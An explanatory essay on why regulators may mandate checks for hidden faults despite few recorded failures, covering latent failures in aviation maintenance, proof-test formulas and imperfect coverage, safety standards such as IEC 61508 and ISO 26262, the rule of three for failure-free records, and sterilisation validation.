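# Regulating hidden faults: when a mandatory check is justified although few failures have been seen

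## What is a hidden fault, and why does a low failure count say little about it?

A standby pump in a hospital basement seizes, but nobody notices because the main pump is still running. Months later the main pump stops, the standby does not start, and the basement floods.

The seized pump had a hidden fault, which is a defect or lost function that gives no sign in normal use. Safety regulators usually act on a record of failures, but a machine with a hidden fault can run for years without a recorded failure. Aviation authorities nevertheless require airlines to look for hidden faults, in some cases from the day an aircraft type enters service. The reasoning behind this practice developed in airline maintenance in the 1960s and 1970s, and it depends on distinguishing a few terms that everyday speech treats as the same.

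### Faults, failures and demands

A fault is a defect in a thing, and a failure is the event in which the thing stops doing what its user needs. Computer scientists place a step between the two. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) presents the scheme of the French engineer Jean-Claude Laprie, in which a fault causes an error (a wrong internal state) and the error causes a failure, which the user experiences. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the system around it. When the standby pump seized, the pump had failed, but the hospital's drainage only had a fault and did not fail until months later.

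An evident failure is one that the user notices when it happens, such as the main pump stopping. In aviation, a failure that nobody detects and no instrument indicates when it occurs is called latent. Whether a failure is evident depends on who is looking. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a manual that United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense, define a hidden function as one whose failure the operating crew will not notice during its normal duties. One of their examples is an aircraft engine's fire detector, which is active whenever the engine runs but gives no indication if it stops working. The other is the engine's fire extinguisher, which is used only in a fire, so the crew finds out only then whether it works. Added instruments can often make a hidden function evident, so a regulator may be able to require a warning light instead of an inspection.

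A demand is an event that can reveal a hidden fault, such as the main pump stopping, an engine catching fire, or a car crash in which the air bag ought to inflate. Exposure time is how long a hidden fault can be present before a check or a failure reveals it. If the caretaker runs the standby pump on the first of every month, a seized shaft can go unnoticed for a month at most. If nobody runs it, the exposure lasts until the main pump stops. Software engineers have a similar notion, fault latency, which *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) defines in two ways, as the time from the fault to the first resulting error and as the time from the fault to its removal.

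A fleet consists of all units in use that share a design or a production process and so may share a fault. Examples are pumps from one foundry and aircraft of one type. Software is the extreme case, because any incorrect code in a program is in every copy of it. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016) gives incorrect code outside the path the program executes as an example of a fault without effect.

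A check is an inspection, test or audit meant to reveal a hidden fault, and its coverage is the probability that it reveals the fault if the fault is present. Coverage is specific to a particular check and a particular fault. For example, running the standby pump for a minute will almost certainly expose a seized shaft but miss a motor that overheats after an hour.

### What a count of failures leaves out

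The usual way to justify a safety rule is to multiply the number of failures counted by the harm each one does. If the total is high, the regulator acts. This works well enough for evident failures, but it assumes that people notice failures, so that a product with many faults will sooner or later generate many reports.

A hidden fault leads to a report only when the faulty part is needed. Suppose that 10,000 buildings each have a standby pump, and that each main pump stops once in twenty years on average. The standby pumps are then needed about 500 times a year. If one standby pump in a hundred has a seized shaft, a hundred basements are unprotected, and about five of them flood each year. The expected number of floods in the first month after installation is less than one, so a regulator who checked the record then would, more likely than not, find no floods, just as if every pump worked.

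A serious objection is that the seized pumps cause only five floods a year, and if society can live with those, the other ninety-five seized pumps did no harm that year. This is correct when the record is long and demands come one at a time and at a steady rate, and simple multiplication then gives the right answer for hidden faults too. The objection fails when the fleet is young. It also fails when one event places a demand on many units at once, such as a storm that stops every main pump in a city, because a history of scattered single demands doesn't show what would happen then.

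Less obviously, the count can also miss hidden failures because of how people classify accidents. Nowlan and Heap stress that a hidden failure has no direct effect but increases the chance that a later failure will have grave consequences. If people log each accident under the failure that triggered it, they will therefore attribute the flood to the main pump and record no failure of the standby.

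Airline records show how much a failure count can depend on who is observing. In the first ten months of 1975 a fleet of Boeing 747s flew 51,400 hours, and according to Nowlan and Heap the flight and cabin crews originated 66.1 per cent of the failure reports made away from the maintenance base. A log of crew reports alone would have missed the other third, which included impending failures that mechanics had spotted and other failures that a crew would not normally notice. These figures don't show how common hidden faults were, because they leave out any that nobody had found. Nobody can say exactly when a hidden function was lost, either, so engineers by convention record the age at which someone discovered the loss.

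### Dormant, untestable and unattributed faults

People call a fault "undetectable" in three quite different situations, and the remedy differs with the situation.

A dormant fault gives no sign in use, but a deliberate test finds it. The seized pump has such a fault, since anyone who switches it on will discover it. *Resilience Design Patterns* separates dormant faults, which become active at some point, from benign ones, which never do. That distinction is often clear only in hindsight. A tester who finds bad code may be unable to tell whether any user would ever have triggered it. A programme of checks will therefore also find some faults that would have stayed harmless for the life of the product, and its cost has to include repairing them.

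An untestable fault can be found only by using or destroying the unit. The standard example is the explosive charge in an ejection seat, since only firing it fully proves that it works, and firing it uses it up. Nowlan and Heap explain that operators replace such devices at set intervals, test the old ones to see whether they would have worked, and lengthen or shorten the interval accordingly. The results apply to the charges still installed only to the extent that those share the faults of the removed ones, so the tests cannot detect a defect peculiar to one installed charge.

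Metal fatigue can break a turbine disk with no observable warning, so the manufacturer tests samples to find their average life, and the airline discards every disk at a conservative fraction of that life, sometimes as little as a third or a quarter. This age limit protects passengers even though no inspection could have found the weakness. In other industries too, a fault that no test can find justifies only control over how people make or use the product, because an inspection would provide no information about the fault.

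An unattributed fault does harm that nobody traces to the product. Failures happen, perhaps often, but the count is low because the records don't link them to the harm. Nowlan and Heap reviewed the 73 fatal accidents of US air carriers between 1965 and 1975, of which eleven involved a mechanical failure. When they sorted the eleven by cause, they used the label "obscure" for accidents in which something had failed but nobody could identify its part in the sequence of events. Remedies begin with investigation and rules on reporting. Testing the units becomes useful once someone has an idea what to test for.

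### The airline rule for hidden functions

Before 1960 airlines overhauled many parts at fixed ages, on the theory that older parts fail more often. Studies of operating data contradicted the theory for many items, and in 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, formed a task force with the airlines to find out what scheduled maintenance could achieve. Engineers at United Airlines began working the lessons into a decision diagram in 1965. In 1968 an industry group published a version known as MSG-1, which teams from the airlines and the FAA used to plan the maintenance of the new Boeing 747. The teams' procedure already made a task compulsory if it was needed for operating safety or to protect an essential hidden function, and required any other task to pay for itself.

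F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, both of United, set out the method in full in 1978 under the name reliability-centred maintenance. Its main practical effect was to reduce scheduled work. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, drawn up on the old principles, scheduled 339 items for overhaul; the first programme for the DC-10, which used a successor to MSG-1, scheduled seven. Because the engineers were willing to cut so much maintenance, the exception they kept carries some weight. Their rules require scheduled maintenance for any item whose failure the crew would not notice, whatever its record. Priority depends on a failure's consequences, not its frequency; the analyst uses the failure rate later, when deciding how often to test. An analyst who is unsure whether the crew would notice a failure must assume that it would not.

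Hidden faults matter, according to Nowlan and Heap, because they can lead to multiple failures. Some aircraft have elevator controls with two concentric shafts, so that either can break without loss of control. If one breaks unnoticed, the aircraft keeps flying on the other, and a second break would be disastrous. In Nowlan and Heap's example of a similar pair, each item has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a given flight. The chance that both fail on the same flight is one in 10,000, but if one has already failed unnoticed, the chance that the second fails is one in a hundred on each flight.

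The remedy for a hidden fault is a failure-finding task, a scheduled inspection for failures that have already happened. For example, mechanics check the crew's smoke goggles for loose seals and scratched lenses, and the engine fire-warning system is tested before every flight. Such a task is used only where no other kind of maintenance is both applicable and effective. It does not make the first failure less likely, but it shortens the period in which a second failure could coincide with it.

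Nowlan and Heap also say that failure-finding tasks are always effective if the interval is short enough, which is too strong as a general claim. Repeating a test shortens the exposure only to faults that the test can reveal. A caretaker who runs the standby pump for one minute every day will keep missing the overheating motor. Airline items are a favourable case, because the engineers know what the item is for and the test can exercise that function.

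### The argument for a mandatory check

This maintenance rule needs two changes before it can serve as an argument about regulation. The calculation for the multiple failure assumes that the two items fail independently, but a regulator worries about one fault repeated across a fleet. The manual is also written for operators, and while airlines already had to submit their maintenance programmes to the FAA, most pump owners have no such oversight. With those changes, the argument is as follows.

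1. The low count of recorded failures is weak evidence that the fault is rare, because there have been few demands or because people would not have traced the harm to it.
2. Once present, the fault persists until a demand or a check reveals it.
3. Many units in the fleet may share it.
4. When a demand meets the fault, the harm is severe.
5. A check with useful coverage of this fault exists.
6. Too few owners or manufacturers would perform the check unprompted.

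A regulator can therefore have good reason to make the check mandatory even when few failures have occurred. Whether it does depends partly on the cost of the check, which the premises do not include.

A low failure count is weak evidence that a product is safe, so it is not a strong objection to a mandatory check. It is not a reason for one either, because any product might have a fault that nobody has seen, and regulators would then have to inspect everything. The case for a check has to rest on other evidence, such as a design analysis showing that a vital function has no indicator, a sample of units that someone has taken apart, or a single failure whose cause applies to the whole fleet.

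Regulators also need to show that the fault lasts long enough for a check to find it. *Resilience Design Patterns* describes a bit of computer memory that radiation flips to the wrong value. The fault is dormant until the program reads the bit, and it vanishes if the program writes over it first. A monthly inspection would rarely catch such a fault, however many machines had it between inspections.

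Most of this can be investigated. Engineers can count demands, establish how the fault arises and how long it lasts, and trace which units came from the same process. They can measure coverage by planting known faults in some units and counting how many the check finds. How many owners already perform the check is also a factual question, but why the others neglect it is a question for economics. Liability may be weak, or buyers may be unable to tell a tested product from an untested one.

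Engineers can estimate how many people a failure would injure, but it takes judgement to decide whether harm is severe, whether coverage is useful, and whether there are too few voluntary checks. The premise that units built to one design may share a fault is true of any such units, so it means little without evidence of how likely they are to share one.

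## How much risk does a fault add while nobody can see it?

A hidden fault does harm only if the faulty equipment is needed before anyone finds the fault. The risk depends on how often such faults occur and how long they last, and engineers who design safety equipment combine the two in a short formula.

### Deriving the formula

For example, a chemical tank may have a valve that should close when the tank is about to overfill. The valve stands open for years, and if it sticks open, nothing about the tank changes. A demand occurs when the tank is about to overfill, and an accident occurs when a demand arrives while the valve is stuck.

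Suppose that the valve sticks at a constant rate of L per hour and that a technician tests it every t hours. The probability that it has stuck by a time s after the last test is 1 − e^(−Ls), which is almost exactly Ls when that product is small. The probability thus rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to Lt just before the next, and the test brings it back to zero. Its average is half the peak:

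average unavailability ≈ L × t ÷ 2

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of Norwegian teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, interprets this number as both the average probability that the device cannot respond to a demand and the fraction of time it is out of action. The second interpretation leads quickly to the same result, because the valve sticks in a fraction Lt of the intervals, on average halfway through, and stays stuck for the remaining t/2 hours.

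If demands arrive at a rate of d per hour, the accident rate follows by multiplication:

accident rate ≈ d × L × t ÷ 2

This assumes that both rates are constant, so the valve does not wear out. It also assumes that demands are independent of the valve's condition, and that repair is immediate and leaves the valve as good as new. Finally, it assumes that the test is perfect. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen define a perfect test as one that reproduces the conditions of a real demand, reveals every fault and introduces none. They admit that such tests are not realistic but consider the assumption close enough in some cases.

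### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Let the valve stick once in a million hours on average (L), and let the tank start to overfill once in 100,000 hours (d), or about once in eleven years. If the technician tests the valve every 10 hours, its average unavailability is five in a million, and the accident rate is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or 0.05 per billion hours. If nobody tests it during a service life of 60,000 hours, the accident rate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 294 per billion hours. (Lt is now 0.06, which is large enough to make the shortcut slightly inaccurate. It would give 300.)

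The valve sticks equally often in both cases, but the accident rates differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. In a fleet of 1,000 such valves, roughly 60 will stick over 60,000 hours, whether or not technicians test them. The formula predicts about 18 overfilled tanks without tests and 0.003 with a test every ten hours.

These are averages over all valves. On a valve that has already stuck, the accident rate is d, or 10,000 per billion hours, and it stays there until someone finds the fault. Engineers call this the specific risk.

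The formula also requires demands to be much rarer than tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below one. This product is 0.0001 for the ten-hour tests but 0.6 for the untested valve, so the figure of 294 is somewhat too high. If the first accident ends the valve's service, the correct figure is about 243. Where demands come much more often than tests, nearly every failure leads to an accident before a test can reveal it, and the accident rate approaches L. More testing achieves little when demands are that frequent, and the owner needs a more reliable valve or a continuous monitor.

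Designers usually work back from a target accident rate to find how often to test. The longest acceptable interval between tests is twice the target divided by the product of d and L. For a target of one accident per billion hours, the figure that aircraft design rules use for catastrophic failures, that interval is 200 hours. A valve that sticks half as often could go 400 hours between tests. Aircraft manufacturers use similar reasoning to set some compulsory inspections, known as certification maintenance requirements.

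A technician who follows the 200-hour schedule will find a stuck valve about once in 5,000 tests, or once in 114 years for a single valve. Lundteigen and Rausand make the same point with a component that fails twice as often and is tested once a year. It will pass about 56 tests before it first fails one. An owner of 25 such components can expect a failed test roughly every second year, but someone with only one may reasonably conclude from experience that testing is a waste of time, even when the schedule is exactly right. That is one possible reason why too few owners would carry out a useful check unprompted.

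### When the test misses some faults

Real tests have less than full coverage. Suppose that a test reveals a fraction c of the ways in which the valve can stick and never reveals the rest. The faults it misses remain until the end of the service life T, or until an overhaul that restores the valve completely. The unavailability then has two parts:

average unavailability ≈ c × L × t ÷ 2 + (1 − c) × L × T ÷ 2

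With c at 0.9, t at 200 hours and T at 60,000 hours, the first part is 0.00009 and the second is 0.003. The accident rate is then 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 31 per billion hours. With a perfect test, the same schedule met the target of one per billion hours.

| Testing | Share of time the valve is stuck | Accidents per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test every 10 hours | 0.0005% | 0.05 |
| Perfect test every 200 hours | 0.01% | 1 |
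| 90% test every 10 hours | 0.30% | 30 |
| 90% test every 200 hours | 0.31% | 31 |
| No test | 2.9% | 294 |

Testing twenty times as often removes one accident in 31, because 97 per cent of the risk comes from the tenth of faults that the test always misses. Such a test cannot remove more than nine-tenths of the risk, however often it is done. Adding an occasional thorough check is far more effective, and the target would be met by running the test that finds 90 per cent of faults every ten hours and doing a complete overhaul about every 1,900 hours.

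HSE's own example is similar, again with made-up figures. A shutdown valve fails dangerously 0.016 times a year, and the plant stops for a full test only every four years, so the average unavailability is 0.032. A partial test, which moves the valve part of the way every three months, reveals a solenoid that does not vent or a valve stuck open. It does not reveal a valve that fails to close fully, or some remaining unknown failures. The partial test lowers the average unavailability to 0.015, and even an hourly one could not bring it below 0.014. Operators accept partial tests because a full test often means shutting down the plant, which is expensive and, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, adds risks of its own.

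The accident rate in the example depends heavily on what "90 per cent coverage" means. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the fraction of faults that a test can reveal from the probability that it reveals a fault on a given occasion, and then set the difference aside. If each test has an independent 90 per cent chance of revealing any fault, the next test will probably catch what the last one missed. The average fault then lasts 122 hours instead of 100, and the accident rate is about 1.2 per billion hours, not 31. Anyone who relies on a coverage figure therefore needs to know whether a second test is likely to find what the first one missed.

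Coverage is also hard to estimate. One method that Rausand and Lundteigen describe is to list the ways a device fails, take the share of each from historical records, and have experts judge how likely the test is to reveal each one. The estimate is the average of those likelihoods, weighted by share. It omits any kind of failure that nobody listed, although HSE's figures include a line for unknown failures, with the assumption that the test reveals none of them.

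### How safety standards use the calculation

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes this arithmetic in ordinary design work. It divides failures into safe ones, which at worst cause an unnecessary shutdown, and dangerous ones, which may stop the system from working when it is needed. Built-in diagnostics reveal some dangerous failures at once, and the fraction they reveal is called the diagnostic coverage. The rest are "dangerous undetected" failures, and their rate is L in the formula. If a valve has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics catch 90 per cent of them, L is one per million hours. The periodic inspection for the remaining failures is called a proof test, and its coverage, c, is separate from the diagnostic coverage.

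*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the standard sets a target for the probability of failure on demand, which is the average unavailability, when a system faces no more than one demand a year. When a system faces more, the target is for dangerous failures per hour. The standard itself, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), allows no target lower than one failure in 100,000 demands for a single system with infrequent demands, because it holds that relatively complex systems cannot at present do better. The calculated figure for the valve tested every ten hours is half that limit, so an electronic system of any complexity could not claim it.

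British inspectors use the standard and its process-industry version as a benchmark of good practice at major chemical sites. The proof tests at these sites sometimes miss faults that the calculation assumed they would reveal. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several reasons. Testing would destroy some components, such as the canisters that suppress explosions. Others cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or testing them would expose workers to toxic or flammable material. Sometimes the test method is inadequate. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, say it is too optimistic for many applications to assume that proof tests reveal every fault. Bell and Main (2012), in *Proof Testing … the Challenges*, conclude that a plant designed around perfect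 tests may miss its risk target if its operators perform imperfect ones. The plant's failure record may not show this for years.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard derived from IEC 61508, grades systems from A to D by the stringency they need. In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives the limits for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 per billion hours at level D and 100 at level C. Its example is an electric power-steering system in which one chip could make the motor turn the wheels uncommanded, a failure that occurs 28 times per billion hours. A check on the motor current catches 90 per cent of these failures and cuts the power through a relay, which leaves 2.8 per billion hours. Because the relay could itself have failed unnoticed, the car tests it at every start, about once an hour on average, without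 involving the driver or a garage.

ISO 26262 adds a requirement for hidden faults, the latent-fault metric. Texas Instruments, which makes chips for cars, describes it as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing latent faults. The engineering blog Systems Synapse gives the targets as at least 60 per cent at level B and 80 per cent at level C; the target at level D is 90 per cent. Because the metric is a percentage, a system built from parts that hardly ever fail has to meet the same target as one built from poor parts, so the requirement doesn't depend on a record of failures. However, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), self-driving cars need so much more computing hardware that many of the standard's detailed analyses become very burdensome or even impossible.

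In the United States, operators of nuclear plants must test standby equipment as a condition of their licences. An emergency diesel generator powers the cooling systems if the grid connection fails, but may otherwise stand idle for years. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard technical specifications, operators start each generator about once a month and run it under load for at least an hour. A generator that overheats after five hours would pass this test, so the specifications also require a run of about 24 hours, typically once per refuelling cycle. The arithmetic supports this combination of a frequent test with limited coverage and a rarer one that reveals more.

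### Where the formula fails

The assumption most likely to mislead is that devices fail independently. Suppose the tank has two valves, either of which can stop the overflow, and the technician tests both every 200 hours. If they fail independently, both are stuck about once in 75 million demands, compared with once in 10,000 for a single valve. If a tenth of all failures strike both valves together, because of corrosion or the same botched repair, both are stuck about once in 100,000 demands. The second valve then reduces the risk tenfold rather than several thousandfold. Lundteigen and Rausand find that shared failures also dominate in a system that needs two working devices out of three. When a tenth of failures are shared, they cause about 87 per cent of the unavailability. HSE's *Control systems* therefore recommends different technologies, separate power supplies and separate test procedures.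 A single cause may also create both the demand and the fault, as when a flood overfills the tank and shorts out the valve's controls. Multiplying d by the average unavailability then greatly underestimates the risk.

Tests can also do harm through wear, new defects, incorrect reassembly, and technicians taking the wrong component out of service, according to nuclear-engineering slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged plants to run fewer rapid cold-start tests of their diesel generators, because the tests were wearing out the engines. Even a test that does no damage adds risk if it disables the device while the hazard continues. If each test of the valve takes an hour, testing every ten hours leaves the tank unprotected a tenth of the time. The accident rate is then about 1,000 per billion hours, more than three times the rate with no tests.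 Slow repairs have a similar effect. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand with two devices and annual tests, a month-long repair without protection contributes 57 times as much unavailability as the hidden faults do. An owner who can afford to stop the hazardous process during tests and repairs avoids this added risk.

Equipment that ages does not fail at a constant rate. *Availability of Periodically Inspected Systems with Markovian Wear and Shocks* (Kharoufeh, Finkelstein and Mixon, 2006) instead models wear that speeds up or slows down with the environment, along with sudden shocks that add damage. The mathematics is harder, but engineers can still calculate the system's availability from the model.

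Design faults are a more basic difficulty because they do not arrive at any rate L. If the designer chose a spring too weak to close the valve against full pressure, every valve of that model has been useless since its first day. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, adds that simple duplication does not help, since both copies behave in the same faulty way. An analyst could multiply d by the probability that the design is wrong, but that probability would be a judgement about one design rather than an observed frequency. Repeated testing is also much less useful, because a test at full pressure will reveal the weak spring the first time and a test at low pressure never will. The important question for such a fault, including one shared by every copy of an AI model, is whether a test that can reveal it is done before release.

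The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures, a class that includes design faults, "cannot in general be quantified". Its standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults, based on industrial experience and judgement, and a manufacturer that meets them all may claim to have reached the numerical target. The claim therefore relies on the quality of the manufacturer's process rather than on a measured failure rate. For certain emergency evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability analysis. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities.

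## What does a record without failures prove?

Engineers usually estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the hours of use. If nothing has failed, this gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. But a record without failures does limit how high the rate can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no influence on the next. The probability that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of successes would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5 per cent chance, so they look for the value of p at which

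(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a series of trials produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about three divided by the number of trials, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about one in 100. Even after 900 air bag inflators pass a test programme, it is still about one in 300. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials without a failure, whether testers are firing inflators or putting prompts to an AI model.

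*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It is easy to misread as the probability that the true rate is below the bound. In the paper's example, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is as safe as they are.

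### What counts as a trial

A hidden fault shows only when the equipment has to work, so only those occasions count as trials. Suppose again that there are 10,000 standby pumps, and that no basement floods in the first month. Only about 42 of the pumps had to start, so the upper bound on the share with seized shafts is about 7 per cent, and the true figure of 1 per cent is well within it. A regulator who counted all 10,000 pumps as successes would wrongly put the bound at 0.03 per cent.

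Trials also have to resemble use. A hundred one-hour runs of a diesel generator are no evidence about its sixth hour.

Independence is harder to judge. A thousand copies of a program that receive the same input amount to one trial, because they all succeed or fail together. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that an assessor who assumes independence can become far too confident as clean tests accumulate. If the assessor has certain kinds of doubt about independence, further clean tests can eventually reduce confidence, because a very long clean run is also what one would expect if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

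Finally, the bound assumes that testers notice every failure. If they recognise only half of them, it doubles to 6 ÷ n. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan and brake. When the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct from the logs what the car would otherwise have done. Some records list the monitor's failures without separating needless braking from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

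### Three billion hours

By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the aircraft target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. One unit would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand units running side by side would need 340. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required total rises to 4.7 billion hours.

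In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined whether software engineers could avoid this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

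One possible shortcut is to test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate the trend. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

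Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the answer most versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than if the versions had failed independently. Rarer joint failures could go undetected in any feasible test. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and, by assuming independence, estimate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

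An exception, which matters for standby equipment, is a program that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. Even with monthly inputs, someone has to judge whether each of about 14 million answers is right.

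In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They considered redundancy and good engineering practice as well as testing, and found that all of this evidence combined would often fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Society could do without a system that can't be shown to meet its requirement, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

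*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) stands by this message but denies that it set a numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether to trust the simulation and the automatic checking of its results. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to have a failure probability of at most one in ten million demands, while a newly proposed British reactor needed one in a billion.

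### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statisticians include this knowledge by starting with a degree of belief and revising it as results come in. An assessor could assume too much at the start, so Zhao and colleagues ask for only a partial belief and then calculate with the least favourable assumptions that fit it.

In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road test that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which means odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. If the car misses its goal, the least favourable assumption is that it is only just worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest case to detect. Under that assumption, m miles without a death multiply the odds by e^(m(p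 − g)), where p is the human death rate per mile and g is the goal, a hundredth of p. The test therefore takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The same formula helps much less with the aircraft target. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the true rate is a hundredth of the target, the test still takes about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years. An assessor who started with 95 per cent confidence would need no test. Any feasible test would therefore add very little, and the case for meeting the target would rest almost entirely on whatever justified the initial belief.

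Software updates weaken the case further. Suppose that version A has driven its 69 million miles and the company releases version B. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that it is no worse than A, and 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent sure. The second figure is higher than A's because the assessor's strong initial belief was about A.

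Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that certifiers are really judging whether software has any serious fault at all. If the probability that it has none is q, and faulty software fails on a given flight with probability f, the chance of n flights without a software failure is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. If q is 0.99, the chance of a clean record over the life of the aircraft type is at least 99 per cent. Test flights protect against q being wrong. But there may be a thousand test flights before certification and as many as a billion flights in service, so the tests can justify confidence only in the first few months of a small fleet's operation. If those months pass without a failure, they justify confidence in the next few months of a larger fleet's operation.

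Rushby and colleagues say this theory still needs testing, including by asking certifiers what value of q they would defend. It seems to describe how aviation works, and it implies that the first passengers provide part of the evidence.

### Why a sterility test cannot establish sterility

Makers of sterile products have the same difficulty with much simpler objects. Contamination in a sealed vial is an untestable fault, like a dud charge in an ejection seat, because a laboratory has to open the vial to check for growth. The manufacturer can therefore test only a sample, commonly 20 units from a large lot. If 1 per cent of the lot is contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent.

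| Share of the lot that is contaminated | Chance that 20 sampled units are all clean |
|---|---|
| 14% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| One in a million | 99.998% |

If one unit in a million is contaminated, the test would reject about one lot in 50,000, so it is almost useless at that rate. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need to test three million units and find no contamination to support a claim that the rate is that low. Most lots are far smaller, and testing destroys the units.

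Manufacturers therefore study the steriliser. Their target is a sterility assurance level, the probability that a unit still carries a living microorganism after sterilisation. For injections and surgical implants it is usually one in a million. Steam at a fixed temperature kills a roughly constant fraction of microbes each minute. Suppose each unit starts with 1,000 microbes and nine in ten of the survivors die every minute. After three minutes an average of one is left, and after nine minutes one unit in a million has a survivor. The manufacturer can count survivors in the early minutes and use the death rate to calculate how many would remain later.

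To check the calculation, technicians put strips carrying a million heat-resistant spores in the parts of the load that are slowest to heat, and run the steriliser for half the planned time. Each spore counts as a trial, so if all of them die, the rule of three gives a survival probability of at most about three in a million. If the second half of the run is as deadly as the first, the limit for the full run is about nine in a trillion. Spores on one strip are not fully independent because they share the same local temperature, which is a reason to put strips in many places.

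The sterility assurance level is an extrapolation, like the trend of bug fixes that Butler and Finelli rejected, but the evidence for it is far better. Microbiologists have measured how heat kills spores through many tenfold reductions in their number, and nobody has a comparable law for programming errors. The level covers only what happens in the steriliser, so packs need a separate check for later leaks.

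### A legal duty to validate the process

American law made this practice a general duty for makers of medical devices. Under section 820.75 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), manufacturers had to validate a process "with a high degree of assurance" where its results "cannot be fully verified by subsequent inspection and test". They also had to document the validation, with the date and the approver's signature, and monitor the process afterwards.

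The duty to validate a manufacturing process didn't depend on any record of failures. A firm had to validate its steriliser even if its products had never harmed anyone, but it didn't have to validate a process if it could fully inspect every finished part. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) told inspectors to check whether a later test could verify the results before looking for a validation study. It defines process validation as objective evidence that a process consistently meets specifications set in advance.

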